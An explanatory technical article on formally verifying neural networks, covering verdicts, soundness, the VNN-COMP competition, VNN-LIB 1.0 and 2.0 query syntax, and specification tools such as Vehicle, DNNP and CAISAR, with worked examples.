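# Standard formats for describing AI verification problems and reporting their results

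## What a verification problem consists of, and why its description needs a standard

A neural network is a function whose internal numbers a computer has fitted to data. It takes in numbers, such as the pixel values of an image or the readings of an aircraft's sensors, and computes other numbers, such as a score for each possible label. Verifying a network means proving or disproving a stated property of it over a whole set of inputs, whereas testing tries only a sample of them. A property is a precise statement about the network's behaviour that is either true or false, such as "for every input in this set, the output stays below 1".

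Programs that attempt the proofs are called verifiers or solvers. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) counted more than 20 verification algorithms from the preceding few years. A verifier's result is useful to outsiders, such as auditors or rival research groups, only if they can find out exactly what the program checked. Most of the field now records this in two formats, ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) for the trained network and VNN-LIB for the property. Both are standard in VNN-COMP, the yearly International Verification of Neural Networks Competition.

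### The parts of a verification problem

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Arnon et al., 2019) defines a verification problem by a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The property holds if f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. Robustness of an image classifier fits this form. X contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount ε in each pixel, and Y contains every list of scores in which the correct label scores highest. Rules for controllers also fit. The ACAS Xu networks, a standard test case, advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions, and one property checked on them is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

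In practice the description also needs a time limit, because a verifier's failure to answer means little to a reader who does not know how long it was allowed to run. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines a competition instance as a property, a network and a timeout. The original ACAS Xu runs took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu instance.

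The statement of a verification problem should also specify the arithmetic, which is easier to forget. In theory a network computes with real numbers, but a computer rounds at almost every step, and the rounding depends on the number format and the order of operations. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that many verifiers still reason about the theoretical version. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) illustrates the danger with one theoretical network and three deployments of it, including one in a hostile environment where the network swaps its classes. A proof about the theoretical network does not automatically cover any of the three.

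A verifier returns a verdict, whose vocabulary confuses newcomers because verifiers work on the problem in negated form. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem as a search for an input that lies in the allowed set and produces an unacceptable output. A property written this way, as a description of its own violation, is called a query. If such an input exists, the query is satisfiable and the verdict is "sat". If none exists, the verdict is "unsat" and the property holds. "Unknown" means that the verifier established neither.

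A result of sat therefore means that the property does not hold, and the input that satisfies the query is a counterexample. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a very simple example, in which a function returns its input unchanged and the property requires an output of at least 1 for every input within 0.1 of 1. The input 0.99 violates this property.

### A network small enough to verify by hand

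Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, two internal values and one output:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- y = h1 + h2

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves all others alone. Both inputs range over [0, 1], and the requirement is that y never exceeds 1. The full problem looks like this:

| Part | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Model | the three formulas above |
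| Input set | 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 |
| Property | y ≤ 1 |
| Query | an allowed input with y > 1 |
| Arithmetic | exact real numbers |
| Time limit | 60 seconds, say |
| Verdict | unsat, unknown or sat, depending on the method and the limit on y |

A person can quickly see that y is the distance between x1 and x2, which cannot exceed 1, but verifiers have to work from the formulas. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, carries a lower and an upper bound through each step. The difference x1 − x2 lies in [−1, 1], so h1 lies in [0, 1], and by the same reasoning so does h2. Adding the two ranges gives [0, 2] for y.

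The method has not proved the requirement, because its upper bound of 2 is above the permitted 1. It has not refuted the requirement either, because it has produced no input for which y exceeds 1. The correct verdict is therefore "unknown". The bound is loose because the last step adds the largest h1 to the largest h2, as if both could occur at the same input. But h1 reaches 1 only at the input (1, 0) and h2 only at (0, 1), and at least one of them is zero at every input.

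Splitting the problem on the sign of x1 − x2 removes the difficulty:

1. Where x1 ≥ x2, the difference x1 − x2 lies in [0, 1] and x2 − x1 is never positive. So h2 = 0, h1 lies in [0, 1], and y lies in [0, 1].
2. Where x1 ≤ x2, the roles swap. Now h1 = 0, h2 lies in [0, 1], and y again lies in [0, 1].

Every allowed input falls under one case or the other, so y never exceeds 1 and the verdict is unsat. This technique of splitting a problem into cases and bounding each one is called branch and bound. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools of 2026 still use it, with much tighter bounds than these.

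If we lower the limit to y ≤ 0.8, the input (1, 0) violates it, because it gives h1 = 1, h2 = 0 and y = 1. The verdict is then sat, which anyone can confirm by hand.

Small changes to the description can flip these verdicts. For the original requirement, the query must describe y > 1. Someone who writes y ≥ 1 gets sat, because y is exactly 1 at (1, 0). This mistake is easy to make. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) criticizes VNN-LIB for leaving users to negate their properties by hand, and Agate, a tool in the 2026 competition, could not read strict inequalities.

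The arithmetic also matters for the limit of 0.8, which has no exact binary form. The nearest value in the common 32-bit format is about 0.80000001. With x1 at that value and x2 at 0, the output exceeds 0.8 in exact arithmetic but equals the limit as a 32-bit program stores it. Whether this input is a counterexample depends on which arithmetic the problem specifies.

### Proof, testing, and what a verdict guarantees

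Testing runs the network on chosen inputs and checks the outputs. It can refute a property, but it cannot prove one when there are infinitely many inputs. In the example, with the limit at 0.8, the bad inputs fill two corners that make up 4% of the input square, and 100 random tests would all miss them about 2% of the time. With the limit at 0.99, the bad corners shrink to 0.01% of the square, and even 1,000 random tests would all miss them about 90% of the time. At a limit of 1, every test passes, but this does not prove the property. An attack that steers towards bad outputs is more likely to find a violation than random testing, but, as Brix and colleagues note, a failed search does not imply that the property holds.

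A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns sat or unsat. Interval arithmetic on the example is sound but incomplete. Its range [0, 2] contains every output the network can produce, so a requirement that holds for the whole range also holds for the network. But the range also contains many values the network cannot produce, so some true properties go unproved. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining networks' decisions, calls this outcome a "don't know" state.

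Definitions of soundness vary. Liu and colleagues require only that a sound tool's "holds" answers be reliable. They allow for tools that return "violated" whenever the computed range extends outside the acceptable set, which in the example would mean reporting a violation of a true property. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires counterexamples to be genuine. Such a tool is sound only by the first definition, so a claim of soundness should state the definition it uses.

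An unsat result can mean different things from different tools, as two entrants in the 2026 competition show. SuperSimple, a basic baseline, first searches for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property with bounds, and returns unknown if neither works. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, against 3,164 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. SobolBox runs the network on many sampled inputs, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and reports unsat if the range it finds stays within the requirement. That range may be too narrow, because the search can miss inputs that produce more extreme outputs. These results are described as "high-confidence but unsound" in SobolBox's entry in the competition report, but they look the same as proofs in a results file.

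Time limits also restrict completeness in practice. For one of the 2026 benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems with a cutoff of 1,000 seconds each. It timed out on 2,994 of them overall, and on 14% of the problems for one network. Soundness is usually a claim about a method, and the code that implements the method can contain mistakes. Ladner and colleagues list at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the thirteen tools in 2026, including the winner.

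### Every tool with its own format

For years, running a second verifier on the same problem meant rewriting the problem. Reluplex, one of the earliest tools, read networks in its own format, and its properties were written into its source code. Neurify used a different format and also kept its properties in code, so a user with a new kind of property had to write more code and recompile. Planet expected the network and property together in one file. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (2019) needed a separate translator for each verifier. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022) still reported no consensus on a single input format.

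The lack of a standard format affected benchmarks most. The ACAS Xu problems were first written in Reluplex's format, and researchers then converted them to Planet's format for two other tools and to ONNX for another, with the properties again hard-coded. Shriver and colleagues found that no other verifier had used a set of self-driving problems that came with Neurify, because of its format. Even tools that accepted ONNX supported different subsets of its operations, with the ERAN family handling 22 and Marabou 12.

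Their remedy, DNNV, is a translation framework for 13 verifiers. The user supplies an ONNX network, a property in DNNV's own language and the name of a verifier. DNNV then

1. simplifies the network, for instance by folding a normalisation step into the layer before it;
2. rewrites the property into a form the chosen verifier can handle;
3. translates both into that verifier's input format and runs it;
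4. returns sat, unsat or unknown, and in the case of sat runs the network on the counterexample to confirm the violation.

Shriver and colleagues tested DNNV on 19 existing benchmarks. Of the 223 pairings of verifier and benchmark that could in principle work, 68 (30%) worked without DNNV and 166 (74%) worked with it. One verifier, Planet, worked on 16 benchmarks instead of 5. This is strong evidence that formats, more than algorithms, had limited which benchmarks each verifier could run on. But DNNV gives each verifier a rewritten network and property, so anyone relying on the verdict has to trust the rewriting as well as the verifier. A format that verifiers read directly avoids much of this problem.

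A neighbouring field already had such a format. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers decide whether some assignment of values makes a logical formula true, where the formula may involve arithmetic, arrays or text, and SMT-LIB is their common language. In *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023) credit SMT-LIB, similar libraries for other kinds of logic, and the competitions around them with a substantial part of the progress in those fields. They proposed VNN-LIB in the hope of the same effect, and based its property language on SMT-LIB.

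Unlike an SMT-LIB file, which contains the whole problem, a VNN-LIB query refers to a network stored in a separate file. Roy and colleagues defend this separation because it lets a verifier work on the same file that will run in deployment. But the query alone does not identify the problem, and its meaning depends on ONNX, which has no formal definition of what its operations compute. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB also had no formal syntax, and developers of different solvers ended up supporting incompatible variants.

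### Comparison, audit and reproduction

People want standard descriptions for different purposes, and the information that serves one purpose may be useless for another. Earlier projects on verifying text classifiers had each used parts of a common procedure in their own way. The safeNLP benchmark's proposers write in the 2026 competition report that this made it hard to "compare or audit the results".

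Comparing verifiers requires identical problems and matching conditions, but not a record of the reasoning behind each verdict. If one tool receives y > 1 and another y ≥ 1, they will return opposite verdicts on the example network, and both will be right. In the first VNN-COMP, in 2020, teams ran their tools on their own machines, which had from 4 to 40 processors and from 16 to 756 gigabytes of memory. Brix and colleagues judge the reported results incomparable for that reason.

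An auditor needs that reasoning. A sat verdict can include a counterexample, which the auditor can check by running the network on it. An unsat verdict comes with no evidence unless the verifier also supplies a proof certificate, a file that a separate, simpler program can check. For the example network, a certificate containing the two cases and their bounds would be enough. VNN-COMP does not yet require such proofs, though Ladner and colleagues name them as a longer-term goal.

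Reproducing a result requires knowing the software versions and settings used. For checking counterexamples in 2026, the competition's organisers fixed the versions of the software that runs the networks (ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, ONNX 1.21.0 and Python 3.12), because a counterexample very close to the limit can pass on one version and fail on another. Roy and colleagues want every verification task to record its ONNX and VNN-LIB versions, which people sometimes leave out. The verifier's own settings matter at least as much. Many of the strongest tools switch between several strategies, each with its own parameters, and teams may tune these for each benchmark. Someone who runs the same tool with its default settings may therefore get "unknown" where the published result was "unsat".

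## Turning a requirement into a formal property

Requirements usually begin as sentences, such as "the car must stay on the road". Before a verifier can use such a sentence, someone must decide which numbers the network receives, which values of those numbers the requirement covers, and which outputs are acceptable. These decisions require judgement, and the verifier does not check them.

The ACAS Xu rules are a fairly easy case. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software formulated them. One is the rule from the previous section: never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The network receives five measurements (distance, angles and speeds) and returns five scores, one for each possible advisory. To turn the sentence into a formula, a developer has to

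1. replace "directly ahead" with an interval for the angle to the other aircraft;
2. replace "approaching" with intervals for the remaining measurements;
3. replace "advise" with a comparison of scores, in which the lowest score wins;
4. require that, for every input within the intervals, some other score is lower than the score for "clear of conflict".

The comparison of scores is easy to get backwards, because in most image classifiers the highest score wins. The interval for "directly ahead" sets the angle at which an aircraft stops being directly ahead, which the sentence leaves open. A proof does not cover an aircraft just beyond that angle.

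### The main kinds of property

Most published properties take one of the forms below. Here f and g are networks, x and x′ are inputs, x̂ is one particular input, and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between x and x′.

| Kind | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | for all x: if ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε, then f gives x and x̂ the same label | Changing the pixels of one photograph by up to 1/255 each never changes its label |
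| Input-output rule | for all x in X: f(x) is in Y | The ACAS Xu rule above |
| Monotonicity | for all x, x′: if x ≤ x′, then f(x) ≤ f(x′) | A wider database search never gets a lower estimate of its number of results |
| Equivalence | for all x in X: ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ δ | A compressed network's scores stay within 0.01 of the original's |
| Global robustness | for all x, x′ in X: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ δ | Similar sensor readings always lead to similar steering commands |
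| Fairness | for all x, x′ in X that differ only in a protected attribute: f gives both the same label | Two loan applicants who differ only in sex get the same decision |

Local robustness has received most of the attention. *The CAISAR Platform*, a paper on one of the specification languages described below, calls the field's progress "heavily geared" towards it. Local robustness is convenient to specify because the developer needs only a labelled photograph and a value for ε, and doesn't have to define what the photograph shows. But each proof covers only the images within ε of one photograph. A robust network can also be inaccurate, since a network that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier has also proved robustness. For one network in the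 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues report an ordinary accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0%, for pixel changes of up to 2/255.

Monotonicity is a property of two runs of the same network, compared with each other. The small network in the previous section, which computes the distance between x1 and x2, does not have this property, because when x2 is 1, raising x1 from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0. A benchmark contributed by Collins Aerospace, whose networks predict the remaining life of aircraft parts, uses a local version of monotonicity, with shifts of 5% to 20% from a given data point.

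Equivalence between the original network and the new one matters after retraining or compression. Two networks with close output values can still make different decisions, because if each score can move by 0.01, two labels whose scores differ by less than 0.02 can change places. Developers who care about the decision can use top-k equivalence, which compares predicted classes instead of values.

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB could not express properties that involve two networks, or two runs of one network, so developers merged the networks into one file. Roy and colleagues object that the merged file is not the one deployed. In version 2.0, a query can declare two copies of one network, or two networks with the same structure but different weights, and verifiers can reuse bounds from one for the other. The 2026 competition had a monotonicity benchmark and an isomorphic-network benchmark based on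 ACAS Xu, each with 50 instances and available only in version 2.0.

Global robustness extends the local formula to every pair of nearby inputs. The small distance network satisfies it with δ = 2ε, since moving x1 and x2 by at most ε each changes the distance between them by at most 2ε. A classifier's labels usually can't satisfy the strict version, because two almost identical inputs on either side of a decision boundary get different labels. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a variant, confidence-based robustness, that allows such changes only close to the boundary.

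Fairness has the same form as global robustness, except that the two inputs must match in everything but the protected attribute. This is a narrow definition of fairness, because a network that discriminates by postcode can satisfy the formula even where postcode is a close proxy for ethnicity.

### From pedestrians and paraphrases to numbers

A carmaker wants its camera network to recognise pedestrians, but none of these formulas refers to pedestrians. Nobody has a formula for which pixel values show a pedestrian, and such a formula would make the network unnecessary. Ideally, the input set would contain exactly the inputs that the network will receive in operation, which Cordeiro and colleagues call the data manifold. This set usually has no precise definition, so developers approximate it with small regions around the training examples.

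The formal input set can differ from the real inputs even when the data is simple. Suppose an input is either "yes" or "no", coded as 1 or 0. The exact input set has two values, but verification slows drastically as the number of separately listed values grows, so developers usually allow the whole interval from 0 to 1. A proof over the interval still covers both real answers, but a counterexample at 0.97 doesn't match any answer a person can give. If the input set is too small, its counterexamples are real, but a proof over it leaves out some of the inputs that matter.

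Two competition benchmarks, one on text and one on camera images, have both problems at once.

The text benchmark, safeNLP, starts from a legal requirement. European Union legislation requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when a user asks, and users can ask in endless ways. The method comes from Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*. For each question in a dataset of such questions, it works as follows:

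1. Generate rewordings, by altering characters and words and by asking Vicuna, a language model, to rephrase the sentence.
2. Convert each rewording into a list of numbers, called an embedding, with a program called Sentence-BERT. In the benchmark, each list has 30 numbers.
3. Enclose the embeddings in the smallest box that contains them all.
4. Ask a verifier to prove that a small classifier labels every point in the box as a question about the chatbot's identity.

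The benchmark has 1,080 such problems, some of them from a second dataset on medical questions, with 20 seconds for each.

An unsat verdict here covers every sentence whose embedding lies in the box, including sentences nobody thought of, but it does not show how many such sentences exist. Casadio and colleagues report that usually only a tiny fraction of the points in a verified region correspond to valid sentences. The box's geometry helps explain this. Each of its 60 faces touches at least one rewording, but it has more than a billion corners, and a set of rewordings can occupy very few of them.

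Shrinking the regions makes them easier to verify but less useful, because they contain fewer unseen sentences. Casadio and colleagues call a region's ability to contain unseen sentences generalisability, and estimate it by generating new rewordings and checking whether their embeddings fall in the verified regions. Regions built from rewordings could be verified more often and contained more new sentences than regions of a fixed size around each sentence.

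The sentences in a box may also differ in meaning. Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is not a question about the chatbot. If the embedding of the second sentence lies in the box, a successful proof guarantees that the classifier will misclassify it. Casadio and colleagues recommend reporting the rate of such embedding errors next to the verification results. The proof also covers only the classifier and not Sentence-BERT, the far larger, unverified network that computes the embeddings.

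The image benchmark, MetaRoom, tests whether a classifier for indoor robots still recognises an object after the camera moves. It uses dense three-dimensional maps of rooms, which make it possible to compute the image at any camera position. Each problem covers a tiny shift or turn of the camera and specifies the lowest and highest value of each pixel across the resulting images. The input set contains every image whose pixels all lie within these bounds, and the classifier must give all of them the correct label out of 20.

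A single number describes the camera movement, but the input set has 5,376 dimensions, one for each colour value in a 32 × 56 image. Because these values can vary independently, the set contains many images that no camera movement could produce. As in the yes-or-no example, the extra images make the property harder to prove, but a proof would still show that the label is stable for every camera position in the range, provided that the recorded bounds are correct.

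Each proof covers only a very small range of movement. Ladner and colleagues give a shift of 0.00001 metres and a turn of 0.00025 degrees as examples. With that shift in both directions, a proof covers a fiftieth of a millimetre, so covering one centimetre would take 500 proofs for one object seen from one direction. The images also come from a stored map, which leaves out changes in lighting and people walking past. MetaRoom is a reasonable test of verifiers, but its proofs are weak evidence that a robot will recognise objects while driving around a room.

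A different approach puts an image generator in front of the network. In the competition's cGAN benchmark, a generator draws a scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as one network whose five inputs are the distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. People can read the resulting property, which is that for distances in a small range, the estimate stays in a slightly larger range. The proof covers only pictures that the generator can draw, so its value depends on how closely they resemble real camera images.

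### One property through Vehicle

Control systems are easier to specify because engineers can state their requirements in physical units. But the networks usually work on rescaled numbers without units, so someone has to convert between the two. Daggitt and colleagues built Vehicle, a specification language with a compiler, to automate the conversion.

One example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a crosswind. The wind shifts by at most 1 unit per time step, the position sensor is off by at most 0.25 metres, and the car must never leave the road. A network receives the current sensor reading x and the previous reading y, and returns a change in velocity, c.

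The property follows from the car's motion. The car's next position equals c + 2x − y, plus the wind shift (at most 1 metre) and the effect of the two sensor errors (at most 0.75 metres together). The edge of the road is 3 metres from the centre, so c + 2x − y can contribute at most 3 − 1.75 = 1.25 metres in either direction. While the car is on the road, sensor readings cannot exceed 3 + 0.25 = 3.25 metres in either direction. The property therefore requires c + 2x − y to lie strictly between −1.25 and 1.25 for all x and y between −3.25 and 3.25. Daggitt and colleagues separately proved, in the proof assistant Agda, that any controller with this property keeps the car on the road at every time step.

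The network expects readings between 0 and 1, which the system obtains by adding 4 to the reading in metres and dividing by 8. In Vehicle, the developer writes this conversion as a function next to the property, and the property itself stays in metres. Vehicle then does the following:

1. It derives the queries. The value can be too high or too low, so there are two.
2. It rewrites both queries in the network's own numbers. The range of ±3.25 metres becomes 0.09375 to 0.90625. If x0 and x1 are the rescaled readings and y0 is the output, one query asks for y0 + 16·x0 − 8·x1 ≥ 5.25 and the other for y0 + 16·x0 − 8·x1 ≤ 2.75.
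3. It runs the verifier Marabou on each query.
4. It reports that the property holds if both verdicts are unsat. If either is sat, it converts the counterexample back into metres.

A road engineer can check the figure of 1.25 metres but has little chance of spotting an error in 5.25 or 2.75.

More complicated properties can produce many queries, and a list of verdicts is useless if nobody knows which property each one belongs to. Vehicle keeps them together in a folder called a verification cache. For a property named "safe", the manual page Vehicle's *Verifying a specification* describes these contents:

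| File or folder | Contents |
|---|---|
| .vcl-cache-index | The list of properties, with the location and hash of the specification, networks and datasets |
| safe-query1.txt, safe-query2.txt | The two queries |
| safe.vcl-plan | Instructions for combining the verdicts into an answer for the property |
| safe.vcl-result | The answer, true or false |
| safe-assignments | Any counterexamples, in the terms of the original property |

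A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice it changes whenever the contents do. Vehicle's "validate" command recomputes the hashes and fails if, for example, someone has retrained the network since the proof. It also fails if someone has only moved or renamed a file. Vehicle does not detect a network that changes while verification is running. Matching hashes show only that the files are the same, so the user still has to trust Marabou's verdicts.

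Daggitt and colleagues also proved that their method of translating properties into queries is sound. Both the language and the proof assume that networks compute with real numbers, so the guarantee does not cover rounding errors.

### How Vehicle, DNNP and CAISAR compare

DNNP is the property language of DNNV, Shriver and colleagues' translation framework. CAISAR is a verification platform whose specification language is based on WhyML, an existing language for program verification. Like DNNV, it can run several verifiers on one property. Daggitt and colleagues point out that neither DNNV nor CAISAR handles the conversion between physical units and network inputs the way Vehicle does.

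| | Vehicle | DNNP | CAISAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of language | Functional language whose types include array sizes | Extension of Python | Typed first-order logic, based on WhyML |
| Main strength | Properties and counterexamples in problem units | Familiar to Python programmers | Widest choice of current verifiers |
| Main weakness | Runs only one verifier | Old software requirements | Types do not include array sizes |
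| Verifiers it runs | Marabou | Nine, including Marabou, ERAN and nnenum | Marabou, PyRAT, SAVer, nnenum, α,β-CROWN and others |

Vehicle and CAISAR can both express properties of several networks and apply a property to a dataset, so one short specification covers thousands of images. Before verification starts, Vehicle's type checking also catches size mismatches, such as a 28 × 28 image given to a network that expects another size.

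Vehicle rejects two kinds of property that its verifier cannot handle: those that multiply input variables together, and those that mix "for every" with "there exists", as in "for every possible output, some input produces it". In both cases, it shows the developer which part of the specification causes the problem, which helps when a specification is more than 300 lines long.

DNNP accepts most ordinary Python expressions, though DNNV's *Introduction to DNNP* mentions some that it does not yet support. Cordeiro and colleagues criticize DNNP's lack of strong typing.

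Vehicle can write its queries in VNN-LIB format, but a developer who wants to use a verifier that Vehicle doesn't support has to run it and combine the verdicts outside Vehicle. According to Vehicle's *Verifier Backends*, the tool's developers rejected α,β-CROWN in April 2023 because of limited compatibility and the lack of versioned releases.

CAISAR's manual lists seven tools, including α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, which came first and third in 2026. One of the seven, AIMOS, tests networks instead of proving anything about them. CAISAR has been able to write VNN-LIB files since June 2023.

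DNNV looks dated. Its package page, *Deep Neural Network Verification*, lists nine verifiers, none of which finished in the top ten in 2026. DNNV also requires Python 3.7, 3.8 or 3.9, which the Python project no longer maintains. It remains useful for rerunning older experiments. For new work, Vehicle suits controllers with physical units, and CAISAR suits anyone who wants to try several strong verifiers on the same property.

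Some verifiers cannot handle certain properties, whatever language the properties are written in. The car property relates the output to the inputs, and Daggitt and colleagues chose Marabou in 2022 partly because many faster tools could only handle conditions on inputs and outputs separately. VNN-LIB 1.0 posed a similar problem for the LinearizeNN benchmark, which adds connections that copy the inputs to the output so that a condition on the output alone can mention both.

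### Specification errors and how to find them

A mistake in the specification can leave the input set empty. If a developer swaps the two limits in the car example, x0 must be at least 0.90625 and at most 0.09375, which is impossible. No input can then violate the property, so a correct verifier returns unsat for any network, and the result file looks the same as one for a meaningful proof. The developer can detect this error by removing the output condition and running the query again. If the input set is not empty, the verdict should be sat, because any allowed input satisfies the remaining conditions. It also helps to check that a few inputs recorded in real operation lie in the set.

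Wrong normalisation is harder to notice than an empty input set, because the proof still covers a range of inputs, but in the wrong place. Suppose the developer divides the readings by 8 and forgets to add 4. The limits become −0.40625 and 0.40625, which look plausible. In metres, they correspond to positions from −7.25 to −0.75, so the proof covers one side of the road and a strip of land beyond it, but not the centre or the other side. The developer can catch this by passing known readings through the code that prepares inputs in the deployed system. A car in the centre of the road gives 0.5, which lies outside the faulty range. Vehicle reduces this risk by doing the arithmetic itself, but the conversion function in the specification still duplicates the deployed code, and the two can differ.

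A property can also be correct but too weak. Every safeNLP problem requires the positive label, so a classifier that labels all sentences positive would pass all 1,080. A good way to find such gaps is to run the specification on deliberately broken networks, such as one with a constant output. If a broken network passes, the specification needs another property, in this case one about sentences that should get the negative label. A property can also be weak because its input set covers too little, which can be checked by measuring how many fresh inputs from real use fall inside the set. For MetaRoom, it would be enough to compare the radius with the distance a robot's camera moves between two frames.

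A property can be stronger than the requirement, for example when it allows fractional values for a yes-or-no input and the verifier reports a violation at 0.97. Someone who knows the application should look at each counterexample in its original units and decide whether it could occur. If it could not, the developer should narrow the input set and record the change, since a later proof will cover only the narrowed set.

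## Writing the property as a query in VNN-LIB

Once a developer has settled on a formula, they write it to a file, which for most current verifiers is a VNN-LIB query. Two versions of VNN-LIB are in use. In version 1.0, which Demarchi and colleagues described in 2023, a query consists only of conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. Version 2.0, released in December 2025, adds declarations, number types and a mathematical definition of what a query means.

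### The worked example in version 1.0

The small network from the first section takes two inputs between 0 and 1 and returns the distance between them. The property is y ≤ 1. In version 1.0, the query looks like this:

```
; Allowed inputs
(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 0.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))

; Forbidden output
(assert (> Y_0 1.0))
```

Lines that begin with a semicolon are comments. Every other line is an assertion, a condition that a counterexample must meet. The operator comes first, so the first assertion means X_0 ≥ 0. Numbering starts at zero, so X_0 is the input x1, X_1 is the input x2, and Y_0 is the output y.

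The first four assertions keep both inputs between 0 and 1, and the last requires an output above 1. A counterexample must satisfy all five, and none exists, so the verdict is unsat.

Solvers rely on the convention that variables beginning with X belong to the input and those beginning with Y to the output, because the file does not specify this.

### "Greater than" or "at least"

As the first section showed, asking for y ≥ 1 instead of y > 1 changes the verdict to sat, because the output can be exactly 1. The two queries differ by one character in the file, but each tests a different property.

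| Property | Last line of the query | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| y ≤ 1 | `(assert (> Y_0 1.0))` | unsat |
| y < 1 | `(assert (>= Y_0 1.0))` | sat, for example at (1, 0) |

The query with `>=` covers more outputs, so an unsat verdict on it would also prove y ≤ 1. A developer whose tool cannot read strict inequalities can therefore submit this version first. If the verdict is sat, the developer has to check whether the counterexample lies exactly on the limit, as it does here. Asking for y ≥ 1.0001 instead would give unsat, but that would prove only that y stays below 1.0001.

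In a classifier, the same choice decides what happens when two labels tie. Ladner and colleagues describe how the competition encodes robustness: the query is satisfied if any of the wrong labels wins. With three labels, of which the first is correct, the condition could be:

```
(assert (or (>= Y_1 Y_0) (>= Y_2 Y_0)))
```

Here a tie counts as a violation. With `>` it would not, and whether that is acceptable depends on which label the deployed program picks in a tie.

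Requirements with two limits bring another trap. Demarchi and colleagues give the example of a cruise controller, a network that suggests an acceleration from the car's speed, its speed relative to the car in front and the distance between them. The acceleration must stay between −3 and 1. They write this as a condition that should hold, whereas VNN-COMP reads every file as the description of a counterexample. Someone who copies the two limits straight into assertions is asking for an input with an acceptable acceleration, and almost any controller has one. The verdict would be sat, apparently a violation. The correct query asks for an acceleration outside the limits, so "and" becomes "or":

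```
(assert (or (< Y_0 -3.0) (> Y_0 1.0)))
```

The limits are also easy to get wrong. In the same paper, the formula gives the range as −3 to 1, but the sentence explaining it gives −1 to 3.

### What version 1.0 left open

Roy and colleagues name four defects of version 1.0.

The first is the lack of a formal syntax, meaning precise rules for which files are valid. Demarchi and colleagues allow two ways of naming an element of an input with several dimensions, such as a pixel in an image. One writes out every index, so that X_0-1 is row 0, column 1. The other gives each element a single number. They say this numbering goes row by row, but their formula goes column by column. In a grid with two rows and three columns, the element in row 0, column 1 is number 1 by the description and number 2 by the formula, so two programmers could both follow the paper and constrain different pixels.

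Every competition tool also needed its own parser, the part of a program that reads the file, and Ladner and colleagues report subtle differences in what these parsers accepted. For example, the Python package *vnnlib* was meant to accept everything that the competition's example parser could read and more, so a file that worked with the package could fail with other parsers.

The second defect was that a query could describe only one network, with one input and one output, so comparing two networks required merging them into one file first, as described in the previous section.

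The third is the lack of number types. The 1.0 in the example could be an exact real number or a 32-bit one, and the query has no way to specify which.

The fourth is the lack of a semantics, a rule that turns any valid query into a definite mathematical problem. Without one, nobody can prove that a solver answers queries correctly, that a tool such as Vehicle generates the right queries, or that a simplified query means the same as the original. The lack also hinders proof certificates, because a certificate must certify an exact statement.

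### The same query in version 2.0

A 2.0 query has three parts, always in the same order: the version number, the network declarations and the assertions. The version number goes on a line that begins with `vnnlib-version`. For the worked example, the rest of the file is:

```
(declare-network distance
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
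(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.0))
```

The first line declares a network named "distance". The second declares its input, X, as a list of two real numbers, and the third declares its output, Y, as a list of one. The assertions are the same as before, except that the index is now in brackets. An input with more dimensions needs one index for each. Exported networks often have an extra first dimension for processing several inputs at a time. The shape here would then be [1,2], and the second number in X would be `X[0,1]`.

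The language has four kinds of declaration:

| Keyword | What it specifies | How it connects to the ONNX file |
|---|---|---|
| `declare-network` | A name, an optional link to an earlier network, and the declarations below | The user pairs the name with a file when starting the solver |
| `declare-input` | A name, a number type and a shape | By position among the model's inputs |
| `declare-hidden` | A name, a number type, a shape, and the ONNX name of a value inside the network | By that ONNX name |
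| `declare-output` | A name, a number type and a shape | By position among the model's outputs |

A network must have one or more inputs and one or more outputs. Roy and colleagues give the example of a network that takes an image and ten numbers describing it, and returns both a box around an object and a score for each of 1,000 labels.

The declared names do not have to match the names in the ONNX file, although Demarchi and colleagues required this in version 1.0. The query therefore still works if someone exports the network again and the software renames its parts. The disadvantage is that the query depends on the order of the inputs. If a new export swaps two inputs with the same type and shape, the query remains valid but applies their conditions to the wrong inputs.

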